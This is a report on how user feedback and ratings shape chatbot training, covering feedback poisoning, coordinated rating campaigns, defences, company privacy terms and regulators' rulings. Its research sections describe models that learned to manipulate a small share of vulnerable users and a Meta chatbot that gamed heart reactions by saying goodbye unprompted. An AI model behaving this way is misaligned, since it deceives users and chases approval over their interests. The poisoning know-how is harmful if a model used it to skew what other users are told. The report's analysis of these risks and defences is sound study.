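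Organizing real people is harder than altering files, and several papers examine what happens when members make mistakes or groups get in each other's way. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), poor coordination cut a group's success from 100% to just under 60% in some cases. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) notes that earlier research mostly assumed a single group with a single goal, whereas real groups differ in size, in what they can change and in how much they know about the model. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of what the others are doing.

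Other work extends the theory to particular platforms. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, cites studies of music-streaming listeners trying to promote lesser-known artists and ride-hailing drivers trying to raise prices. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action, which is another reason to doubt that size alone protects a developer.

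This research makes blame harder to assign, because drivers seeking better pay and fraudsters promoting a worthless product could use the same technique, and the training data might look alike. To tell the two groups apart, a developer or a court would have to consider what each group wanted and whom it harmed.

### What ordinary feedback is worth

Ignoring user feedback would protect a model from feedback poisoning but discard useful information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took complaints and corrections from real conversations and asked two models to revise the answers, with and without the feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed,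 and its verdicts on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. The researchers also did not train either model on the corrections.

Such feedback needs a lot of sorting. In the same study, a model that screened the complaints classified only 47.9% of them as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest included personal preferences, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan.

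Praise can be misleading as well. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) analysed two large collections of conversations and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were thanking the model for doing something it should have refused. Training on approval and disapproval alone lowered one small model's score on a benchmark of difficult requests from 26.0 to 21.3, but improved another model's scores on most of the tests.

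The clearest evidence from a working product comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the heart that a user can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers built a reward model from a million examples and included enough hearts to make up 10% of them, about a hundred times their normal frequency. They then gave this reward different weights alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and tested the results on real users:

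| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column looks odd because users often leave a heart at the end of a friendly chat, and the version with the highest weight learned from this to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. Safety scores also fell somewhat in both trained versions. A habit among the few users who leave hearts had changed how the chatbot spoke to everyone in the test, without anyone attacking the system. Han and colleagues disclosed how heavily they weighted users' reactions, which OpenAI did not do after its trouble with GPT-4o.

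Because far fewer people leave ratings than use the system, a coordinated group can also supply a sizable share of the ratings with few reactions. At Meta's rate, a million replies produce about 1,000 hearts. A group that added 100 more would supply 9% of all the hearts while reacting to only one reply in 10,000.

A small minority of users can also change a model's behavior without trying to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Averaging over all users could easily hide such a change.

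### Defences

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to have protection against data poisoning, but the available defences are all partial. The most obvious is to remove bad examples before training, but when Han and colleagues tried to filter out hearts that rewarded unsafe answers, they saw only a marginal improvement. They kept the adversarial examples and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. This helps with answers that a safety model classifies as dangerous, but it may miss false news about a company or a subtly insecure line of code.

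*DPOison-VL* (2026) tested defences for models that handle both images and text. Filters that looked for unusual images also struggled to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Altering the images before training made attacks harder but did not reliably stop them.

Using another AI model to check users' corrections can screen out valid ones. In real cases where only the answer revised with feedback had fixed the problem, the AI judge used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues preferred that answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge tended to reward improvements in style and miss corrections of substance. A developer that used such a judge to screen feedback might discard the corrections that made the feedback worth collecting. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest giving the model written principles for interpreting what users say, but they did not test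 this as a defence.

Another approach is to limit the damage from bad ratings that get through. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing the pairs of rated answers that affect training most, or giving them less weight. This could also remove or weaken a rare but correct complaint, since it may have an unusually large effect too. Developers can also limit each person's influence. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) analyses collective action against a firm that uses differential privacy, a way of training that restricts how much any one contribution can change a model. A limit per person would restrain one account that submits hundreds of ratings much more than it would restrain hundreds of people who submit one each. It would also apply equally to fraudsters and to workers with a fair complaint.

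*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that poisoned ratings cannot affect training in which a fixed rule, rather than people, scores the answers. An attacker could still interfere if untrusted computers generated the answers. Fixed rules work for checking a sum or testing a program, but they don't help decide whether a reply was kind, clear or fair to a politician, and developers need users most for those judgements.

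Souly and colleagues point out that defenders do have one advantage, because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. To use that advantage after someone reports a harmful answer, the developer must have kept a record of which ratings went into which version of the model.

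## What terms of service and privacy policies say

Outsiders can read a developer's terms of service, privacy policy and release notes, but they cannot inspect its records of which ratings went into which version of a model. In these documents, the largest chatbot companies mostly disclose that they may train on people's conversations, but they reveal almost nothing about when a given conversation enters training or what it changes. Their clauses on responsibility for harm bind only people who accepted the terms.

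### Two reviews of company policies

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines how Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI describe their use of chats. By some estimates, these six US developers hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The Stanford University researchers started with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to find the documents a new customer would see. They read the resulting 28 documents, current in May 2025, by hand and recorded what each disclosed on a fixed list of points, drawn mostly from California's consumer privacy law. A second team member checked each person's work.

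The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default, but the evidence is weaker for some than for others. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that interactions "may be reviewed and retained" to improve services, including AI models. Their table lists Amazon as "not specified". For Google, the table lists a way to opt out, but the text groups the company with Meta as offering no clear one. Researchers reading closely could not settle whether Google offers a clear opt-out, so customers probably can't either.

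Companies also often say that they "may" train on chats. King and colleagues assume that these companies do so unless they rule it out. This assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it does not prove that any particular chat was used for training.

The information was also scattered. To find out what OpenAI did with chats, King and colleagues had to read its main privacy policy, an addendum on data processing and four FAQ pages. California law requires a privacy policy to describe a company's practices comprehensively, and the researchers question whether policies that leave so much to other pages comply. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary pages, where the details of training usually are. The leading chatbots' privacy policies alone take more than 20 minutes to read, according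 to *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read* (Cawley, 2026).

Cybernews, an online security publication, did a much broader review in August 2026, reading the privacy policies of 500 AI companies in 36 countries, according to Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?*. It found that 42% of the companies wrote nothing about training on user data and another 21% addressed it only vaguely. It also found that 9% didn't say how long they keep data and 56% were vague about it.

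These figures describe the whole industry better than they describe the main chatbots. The 500 companies fall into 21 categories, including music and interior design, and the count gives a small design app the same weight as ChatGPT. Some of the silent companies may build on another company's model and train nothing themselves, though a customer could not tell this from their policies. Larger companies had clearer policies, according to Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train*. Brandsit's *Most AI companies do not explain how they use data* notes that Cybernews acknowledges its method cannot verify what companies actually do.

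Cybernews's trustworthiness ranking, which is based on this review, is less useful than the counts. The companies averaged 90 out of 100 for "organisational transparency", largely because basic corporate information is public, according to Compare the Cloud's *Security Scores Average 32/100 as Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Companies on Trustworthiness*. Stanford University (2025) reported an average of 40 out of 100 on its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers topics such as training data and environmental impact. Cybernews ranked Google's Gemini first overall. A year earlier, the privacy company Incogni had ranked Gemini near the bottom, along with Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot, according to Dataconomy's *How AI platforms rank on data privacy in 2025* (2025).

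### How the main chatbots treat consumers' chats

The table below draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and related help pages from late 2026, and on Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The entries for the other three companies rely on what King and colleagues found in May 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the older entries may be out of date.

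| Company | Trains on consumers' chats by default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats | Ratings and other feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | A rating may send the whole chat to training, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Yes | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Used for training and kept for five years |
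| Google | Yes | Unclear | 18 months by default, three years for chats that reviewers have read | Used for training |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | As long as Meta needs them | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not indefinitely | Not specified |

King and colleagues found that every company they studied appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly to investigate abuse or check quality. According to Dataconomy, Incogni found that users of xAI's Grok could opt out of training and that its privacy policy was relatively clear.

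The last column matters most for feedback poisoning and has the largest gaps. Meta's policies did not specify whether the company trained on feedback. None of the policies the Stanford team collected disclosed that hearts could serve as training data, as they did in the experiment by Han and colleagues.

OpenAI calls its training setting "Improve the model for everyone" and turns it on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. King and colleagues criticize the label as a way of making people feel guilty about opting out. The label is also one of the few places where an ordinary user might notice that their conversations can affect what other people see.

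Turning the setting off keeps new conversations out of training, with several exceptions. OpenAI may still train on rated chats and on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work. Separate controls cover voice chats and the additional material that OpenAI's coding tool Codex takes from a programmer's working environment. Archiving a chat does not affect whether it can be used for training. A temporary chat stays out of training, but saving it makes it an ordinary chat that follows the account's usual setting.

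The exception for rated chats also skews the data. Someone who has opted out contributes only the conversations they rate, so OpenAI may receive their complaints and praise without their uneventful chats. A group that wanted to influence the model could opt out and rate only the chats it had prepared for that purpose.

Deleting a chat does not always remove it from OpenAI's training data. OpenAI deletes the chat from its systems within 30 days unless it has already removed identifying details and unlinked the chat from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. In the 18 May version of its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI promised not to try to re-identify de-identified data unless the law required it, with no exception for tracing a coordinated group. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, which tracks the policy, lists a newer version from 10 September.

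People may also read the chats. OpenAI lets authorized staff and contractors read them to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs every access. Meta's policies disclosed less about human review than some of its contractors did. King and colleagues recount that these contractors told reporters they routinely saw details identifying the people whose chats they reviewed.

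Business customers get better terms than consumers. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, unless the customer agrees. Anthropic likewise excluded its commercial, government and education services from its 2025 change. King and colleagues describe this as a two-tier system in which consumers must ask for the privacy that businesses get by default.

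The exemption for a business's data does not protect the business from changes caused by other people's data. If a bank runs its chatbot on OpenAI's API, OpenAI does not train on questions from the bank's customers by default. The model that answers them may still have been trained on consumers' conversations, because OpenAI has released some updates to ChatGPT and the API at the same time.

### Choice or default at Anthropic

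Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only with their explicit agreement. On 28 August that year, the company announced that it was "giving users the choice" to let it use their data to improve its Claude models. An article published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society described the change as training "by default, unless you opt out".

The dispute is about the pop-up window that told existing users about the new terms. It had an "Accept" button and a toggle labelled "You can help improve Claude", according to Bitdefender's *Anthropic Shifts Privacy Stance, Lets Users Share Data for AI Training*. The Verge's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* reported that Anthropic would immediately begin training on the data of users who clicked "Accept" unless they opted out, so the toggle must have been on by default. Users could postpone the decision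 for a few weeks, but after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. New users chose when they signed up.

Anthropic is right that people had to pass through a screen offering a choice before they could keep using Claude. But anyone who clicked the obvious button to get back to work agreed to training and five years of storage, which is what people normally mean by a default. heise online's *Opt-out required* described the change the same way Stanford did. The share of users who left the toggle on would show how much its starting position mattered.

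The permission covered new chats and any old ones the user resumed. A person who reopened a conversation from the previous year to ask one more question could make it available for training, perhaps without realizing it. Anthropic also promised that conversations a user deletes will not go into future training.

### When a chat enters training, and what it changes

Users can usually find out whether a company may train on their conversations, but finding out when it does is much harder. Anthropic explained when its permission to use chats begins, and OpenAI explains that opting out keeps new conversations out of training. Neither company gives the date a chat enters training or names the model trained on it. The tenant who corrected a chatbot about a landlord's notice period could establish that the chat was eligible for training, but not that the company used it.

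The documents give almost as little detail about how training works. King and colleagues found that none of the six companies' policies detailed how the company stores and processes chats, or made clear when, or whether, it unlinks them from users' identities. OpenAI does explain that memory and training are separate and gives each its own setting, which helps users distinguish a change in the model's context from a change in its weights. But the terms and help pages that describe OpenAI's use of ratings do not mention how much a rating counts.

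Release notes, companies' dated announcements of new versions, come closer to describing actual changes. In its *Model Release Notes* for 3 March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant meant to improve its tone, relevance and conversational flow. OpenAI wrote that the update "directly reflects user feedback in these areas". On 16 March it announced another update, to reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…".

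Readers can learn from these entries when the model changed, what OpenAI was trying to improve and, for the first update, that users had some influence. The term "user feedback" is too vague to show how they influenced it. It could mean ratings that served as a reward signal and changed the weights directly, or complaints that employees read before deciding what to fix. If the update made the model worse at something, responsibility might be quite different in the two cases, because in the second an employee would have judged the complaints before acting on them.

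Some entries are more specific. In January 2026, OpenAI identified a change to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant as a new system prompt, so readers could tell that it was a context change. In February, the company admitted that it had unintentionally reduced a setting for how long a model thinks, and restored it. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of o4-mini within a week because automated monitoring had found an increase in content that needed flagging, but the entry does not explain the increase.

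After the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to announce every update and explain known limitations. Its release notes only partly fulfil that promise. A June 2025 entry on voice features lists limitations, including occasional sounds resembling adverts or gibberish, but the 2026 entries on the Instant models describe improvements and mention no new weaknesses. The notes also skip from 9 July to 18 August 2026, omitting the update described in OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), which the company announced in a separate post on 6 August.

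OpenAI also publishes *ChatGPT release notes*, which cover the whole product. The entries for the end of October 2026 are about account switching and usage limits. Someone trying to learn why an answer changed may therefore have to search two lists and the company's blog. They would still find no record of which conversations went into an update, and no comparison of the model with a version trained without them. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but that summary would not show how the content changed the model.

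### What users understand

There is little good evidence on whether people understand these terms and policies. A 2025 survey of 10,000 frequent internet users in Europe and the United States found that 59% were uncomfortable with companies using their data to train AI, according to TechIntelPro's *Usercentrics Report Highlights Transparency as Key to Consumer Trust* (2025). The survey was by Usercentrics, a company that sells software for managing consent. Its 59% figure measures how people feel about the practice, not whether they know that their own chatbot does it.

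King and colleagues rely on older research into privacy policies in general, which found that consumers rarely read them, often misunderstand them and would need hundreds of hours to read all those that apply to them. They also cite the well-known finding that most people leave default settings alone. It is reasonable to expect the same of chatbot users, but it would be better to survey them directly. The survey could ask people who have opted out whether they know that a thumbs down can lead to a whole conversation being used for training, and ask everyone whether they think their ratings affect the answers other people get.

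This gap matters for responsibility as well as privacy. A company has a stronger case for blaming users for shifting its model if those users knew their interactions could change it.

### Who takes responsibility under the contract

Terms of service also divide responsibility between the company and its users. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which have separate terms. If a group of people used ratings to teach a chatbot that an honest shopkeeper is a swindler, the terms would affect each person involved differently.

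Under OpenAI's terms, users guarantee that they have the rights and permissions needed for whatever they type in, but not that it is true or that their ratings are sincere. A separate clause only lets OpenAI use their feedback without restriction or payment. The terms ban illegal, harmful or abusive activity, interfering with the service and bypassing its safeguards, but the list of examples does not mention misleading ratings or coordinated campaigns.

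OpenAI could argue that a smear campaign is abusive or interferes with the service, and it would probably be right. The argument is much weaker against a group of drivers or musicians who coordinate sincere ratings to get fairer treatment. In either case, OpenAI can suspend accounts if it decides that their use could harm anyone, which is quicker than suing hundreds of people for breach of contract. Meta had a more specific rule for its BlenderBot 3 demo, which banned deliberate provocation.

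A customer who believes the false answer and cancels an order bears most of the risk under the contract. OpenAI provides the service "as is" and does not promise accuracy. Users agree to rely on its output at their sole risk and to check it before using or sharing it. The terms also make users responsible for "Content", which includes both their prompts and the model's answers. Under these terms, the customer could be responsible for repeating a falsehood that strangers had trained into the model.

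OpenAI's terms also limit its total liability to the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and a user of the free version at most $100. The limit applies only as far as the law permits, and some countries and states do not allow such clauses. The terms X introduced in January 2026 set a $100 limit and treat users' prompts to its AI as the users' content, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

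Most disputes with OpenAI must go to private arbitration instead of court, unless the user opted out within 30 days of opening the account. Users must bring claims individually and cannot join a class action. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50. These rules especially hinder claims when a retrained model harms many people slightly, because few of them would have reason to pursue $100 alone.

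A business that uses ChatGPT under these terms must indemnify OpenAI, which means covering OpenAI's costs if an outsider sues over the business's use of the service. Ordinary consumers don't have to do this. If a trade directory published the false claim about the shopkeeper and he sued OpenAI, OpenAI could try to recover its costs from the directory.

API customers have a different contract. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI agrees to cover them, with exceptions, against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. That promise would not help a bank whose chatbot had repeated a false accusation of fraud, because such an accusation is not an intellectual property claim.

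The shopkeeper's position is different because a contract generally binds only those who agree to it. If he never accepted the terms, OpenAI cannot use them to cap his damages, send him to arbitration or make him bear the risk of a false answer. OpenAI and its users can agree on which of them ultimately pays, but they cannot agree away his claim. Whether he has a claim depends on general law, such as defamation or negligence. OpenAI might still cite its warnings about accuracy to argue that readers should not have taken the answer as fact, but a court would weigh those warnings as evidence rather than enforce them against him as a contract.

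The injured shopkeeper may well have a ChatGPT account, however, since ChatGPT had 700 million users by August 2025. The arbitration clause covers any dispute relating to OpenAI's services, so OpenAI could try to apply it to him. He could reply that his complaint has nothing to do with his own use of ChatGPT. The clause's wording does not settle who would win.

OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that materially disadvantage users, while all other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. Anyone who disagrees must stop using the service. The notice requirement covers changes to the contract, so retraining the model does not trigger it, even if the model then behaves very differently. OpenAI also states that its privacy policy is not part of the terms, which may make it harder for a user to enforce the policy as a contract. Regulators can still take action over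 promises in a privacy policy and quiet changes to those promises.

Even an announced change can be hard to reconstruct later. According to press reports of Anthropic's August 2025 announcement, users had until 28 September to decide. Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October and recorded the new date in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The announcement is still dated 28 August but now gives only the later deadline. The extra ten days harmed nobody, but a user disputing what they had agreed to would need a copy of the page as it stood when they clicked.

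## Regulators' decisions on training with user conversations

Regulators have penalised companies for training on people's messages without proper consent. In a few other cases, involving data such as photos, home videos and payment records, they have made a company destroy the model it built with that data. They ask whether the company could lawfully use the data and whether it told people. They rarely examine how the training changed the model's behaviour, even when that behaviour made the case famous, as in South Korea in 2021.

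### Lee Luda and the private messages

In early January 2021, South Koreans complained that a chatbot called Lee Luda, or Iruda, was making racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Its developer, Scatter Lab, had given it the persona of a 20-year-old student, and the chatbot had attracted more than 750,000 Facebook Messenger users in less than a month. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the national privacy regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

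The investigators found that Scatter Lab had built the chatbot Lee Luda from private messages on the messaging service KakaoTalk, which it collected through two of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love. It trained the chatbot's model on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database of replies. Lee Luda answered users by sending messages from this database, so a stranger could receive a sentence that a woman had written in a private chat.

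Park (2021), *인공지능채팅 서비스의 개인정보보호법 위반으로 인한 제재처분 사례 분석*, a lawyer's note on the case, explains that the privacy policies of Scatter Lab's two apps mentioned "new service development" and that the company treated logging in as consent. The PIPC rejected this, finding that users could not have foreseen from those words that their messages would go into a chatbot, let alone one that might reveal them to other people. Many current privacy policies say that a company may use chats to "improve" its services, which is hardly more informative.

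On 28 April 2021, the PIPC fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of the privacy law, or about 15 cents for each person whose messages the company had used. It also issued corrective orders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. One violation involved the code-sharing site GitHub, where Scatter Lab had published its models along with 1,431 messages that revealed first names, places and relationships. The PIPC did not penalise the company for the chatbot remarks that had started the scandal, because the law it enforces covers personal information and not what a chatbot says.

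On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court held that Scatter Lab had not obtained users' meaningful consent. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the data and that training was scientific research. The court awarded each affected plaintiff between 100,000 and 400,000 won, and Scatter Lab appealed, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. The highest award would be more than 2,000 times the regulator's penalty per user.

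South Korea has since decided to make this kind of reuse easier. On 20 August 2026, its parliament passed an amendment that will let companies use lawfully collected personal information to develop AI, even if they collected it for another purpose. According to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), this is allowed if disguised or anonymous data would not be enough, or if the development is in the public interest. Companies will need the regulator's approval and must disclose the practice in their privacy policies. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so the stricter rules still apply in December 2026.

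### What the GDPR requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, which includes most chats that a company can link to a person. The company must tell people how and why it uses their data, and it must have a legal basis for doing so. For chatbot training, that basis is usually consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. If the company relies on legitimate interest, people can object for reasons specific to their situation, and the company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. People can also have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when the company processed it unlawfully.

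National regulators disagreed about how these duties apply to AI models, so in September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, for a common position. The EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that December. The opinion guides the national regulators, who must still judge each model on its facts.

The opinion sets out three steps for relying on legitimate interest. The company first needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real; developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. It must then show that it needs the personal data, which it cannot do if a less intrusive method would work just as well. Finally, the regulator weighs the company's interest against the interests of the people whose data it uses.

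Much of that last step depends on what people could reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, users may not expect their data to be used for training even if a privacy policy describes it. The board also suggests asking whether a person's data would affect only the service that person receives or would be "used to modify the service provided to all customers". For example, a chatbot might remember that one tenant likes short answers, or a later version might change the notice period it gives all tenants. The board considers this distinction in terms of what the person whose data is used would expect, and does not address how the change affects other users.

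A company whose case looks weak can strengthen it with safeguards beyond what the law requires. The EDPB's examples include an unconditional opt-out before any processing starts. OpenAI's opt-out is weaker because a thumbs down can override it. Another example is a reasonable delay between collecting data and training on it, which gives people time to exercise their rights. Batch retraining leaves room for a delay, but Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves very little. Regulators would have to decide whether other safeguards could make up for so short a delay.

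The right to erasure raises a harder problem, because a model may retain personal data in its weights. The board rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, deliberately or accidentally. An anonymous model contains no personal data to erase, but the GDPR continues to apply to any other model after training.

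### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's regulator, the Garante, was the first to test these duties on a major chatbot. When OpenAI later challenged the Garante in court, it said it had released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview to gather feedback from a varied group of users. On 20 March 2023 the service suffered a data breach, and ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April on condition that OpenAI took several measures, including a publicity campaign in the Italian media about how ChatGPT uses data (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

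On 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training ChatGPT's models before using personal data, and that its privacy policy was inadequate. The Garante also faulted OpenAI for failing to notify it of the breach, having no system to check users' ages and not running the campaign properly. As an additional sanction, it ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

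The Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or only EU base in one country answers chiefly to that country's regulator for cross-border processing. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish regulator recognised its Dublin subsidiary as one on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its sanctions case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case must move to the country of the new base if the first regulator has not yet made a final decision.

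The judge therefore never considered whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, or whether its notice was good enough. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) wrongly describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) more accurately calls it a procedural defeat with the practical effect of a defeat on the merits. The Garante can challenge the judgment only in Italy's Court of Cassation, on points of law.

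In 2025, the Garante also fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly because it had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data. The Garante left the training of Replika's model to a separate investigation. The Forum overlooks this case when it calls the annulled fine Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind. Even counting the Replika case, Europe has very little settled law on training with conversations, and the annulled decision is now only one regulator's opinion.

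### Ireland, X and Meta

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for most of the large American companies. The commission has mostly obtained changes by negotiating with them and threatening court action.

In the summer of 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to the Irish High Court for training Grok on users' public posts. X used EU users' data for this from 7 May to 1 August, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. The Swiss regulator, the FDPIC, says X introduced its opt-out only on 16 July, so users could not opt out for the first ten weeks. X agreed to stop using the data and deleted what it had collected for this purpose, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The case closed without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful. The FDPIC, applying Swiss law, concluded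 that offering the opt-out was enough.

After X's undertaking, the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced a formal inquiry on 11 April 2025 into the lawfulness and transparency of using EU users' public posts to train Grok. Those posts can include people's public exchanges with Grok. The Forum counted no final Irish decision on generative AI as of March 2026.

The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a second inquiry in February 2026 into sexualised images of real people that Grok appeared to have created. This one does deal with a system's output, but only because the images involve the personal data of the people in them. The commission did not mention in its notice how Grok came to produce them.

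Regulators can obtain changes without a formal order, as the Irish commission did with Meta. In June 2024, Meta postponed its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the commission asked it to. In April 2025, Meta returned with a revised plan that covered adults' public posts and their conversations with the Meta AI chatbot. By then it had agreed to clearer notices, a simpler objection form, more time to object, and filters on the training data and the output. The commission let the training begin in late May 2025 and required a report that October on how well the safeguards were working.

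German consumer advocates made a last-minute attempt to stop Meta from training on public posts, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused them an urgent injunction on 23 May 2025. The court's preliminary view was that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The ruling is of limited help to a company that trains on chatbot conversations, because users tend to regard those as private, which makes their use harder to justify than that of posts anyone can read.

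### The proposed change to the legal basis

A reform under negotiation could settle part of this argument in the companies' favour. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU digital law. One of them, a new Article 88c of the GDPR, would state expressly that a company may base AI training on legitimate interest, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, welcomes the idea as a way to reduce legal uncertainty and reliance on consent, which it considers barely workable in practice. The proposal also included safeguards such as a right to object.

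The EDPB already accepts that legitimate interest can justify training in some cases. The new article would therefore mainly make the outcome easier to predict and give regulators less room to refuse.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, first opposed the change. Their draft of 15 April 2026 explicitly rejected Article 88c, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* presented the decision as final. On 21 October, however, the member states agreed on a position that would free personal data for AI training, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. *AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, called the result "digital expropriation" and said that the member states had "passed" a change to the GDPR.

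The EU member states had agreed only on their negotiating position. The European Parliament must also approve any change, and its political groups were still far apart in early October (Stroebele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). On 19 November, a coalition that included the French human rights league LDH was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). As of December 2026, the existing GDPR therefore still applies, and a company that trains on Europeans' chats must pass the three-step test for legitimate interest or obtain consent.

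### Broken promises in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it concerns something important and is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It is therefore much harder for the FTC to pursue a company that never promised to keep chats out of training than one that broke such a promise.

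In February 2024, FTC staff warned that an AI company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive amendment to its terms of service or privacy policy. The warning was a blog post and has no legal force of its own, but the FTC had already acted on the same principle. In 2004, it took action against Gateway Learning, which sold reading products, for applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one.

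Anthropic told users about its 2025 change in a pop-up window, but the change also applied to old conversations that users reopened. Whether that would count as deceptive would depend on how clearly the window explained it.

The FTC's strongest remedy is to make a company delete the models it trained. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used some of its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. The 2021 settlement imposed no fine, but it required Everalbum to delete those photos and the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

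Later settlements used the same remedy in other industries. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The next year, Amazon's home camera company Ring had to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had unlawfully reviewed.

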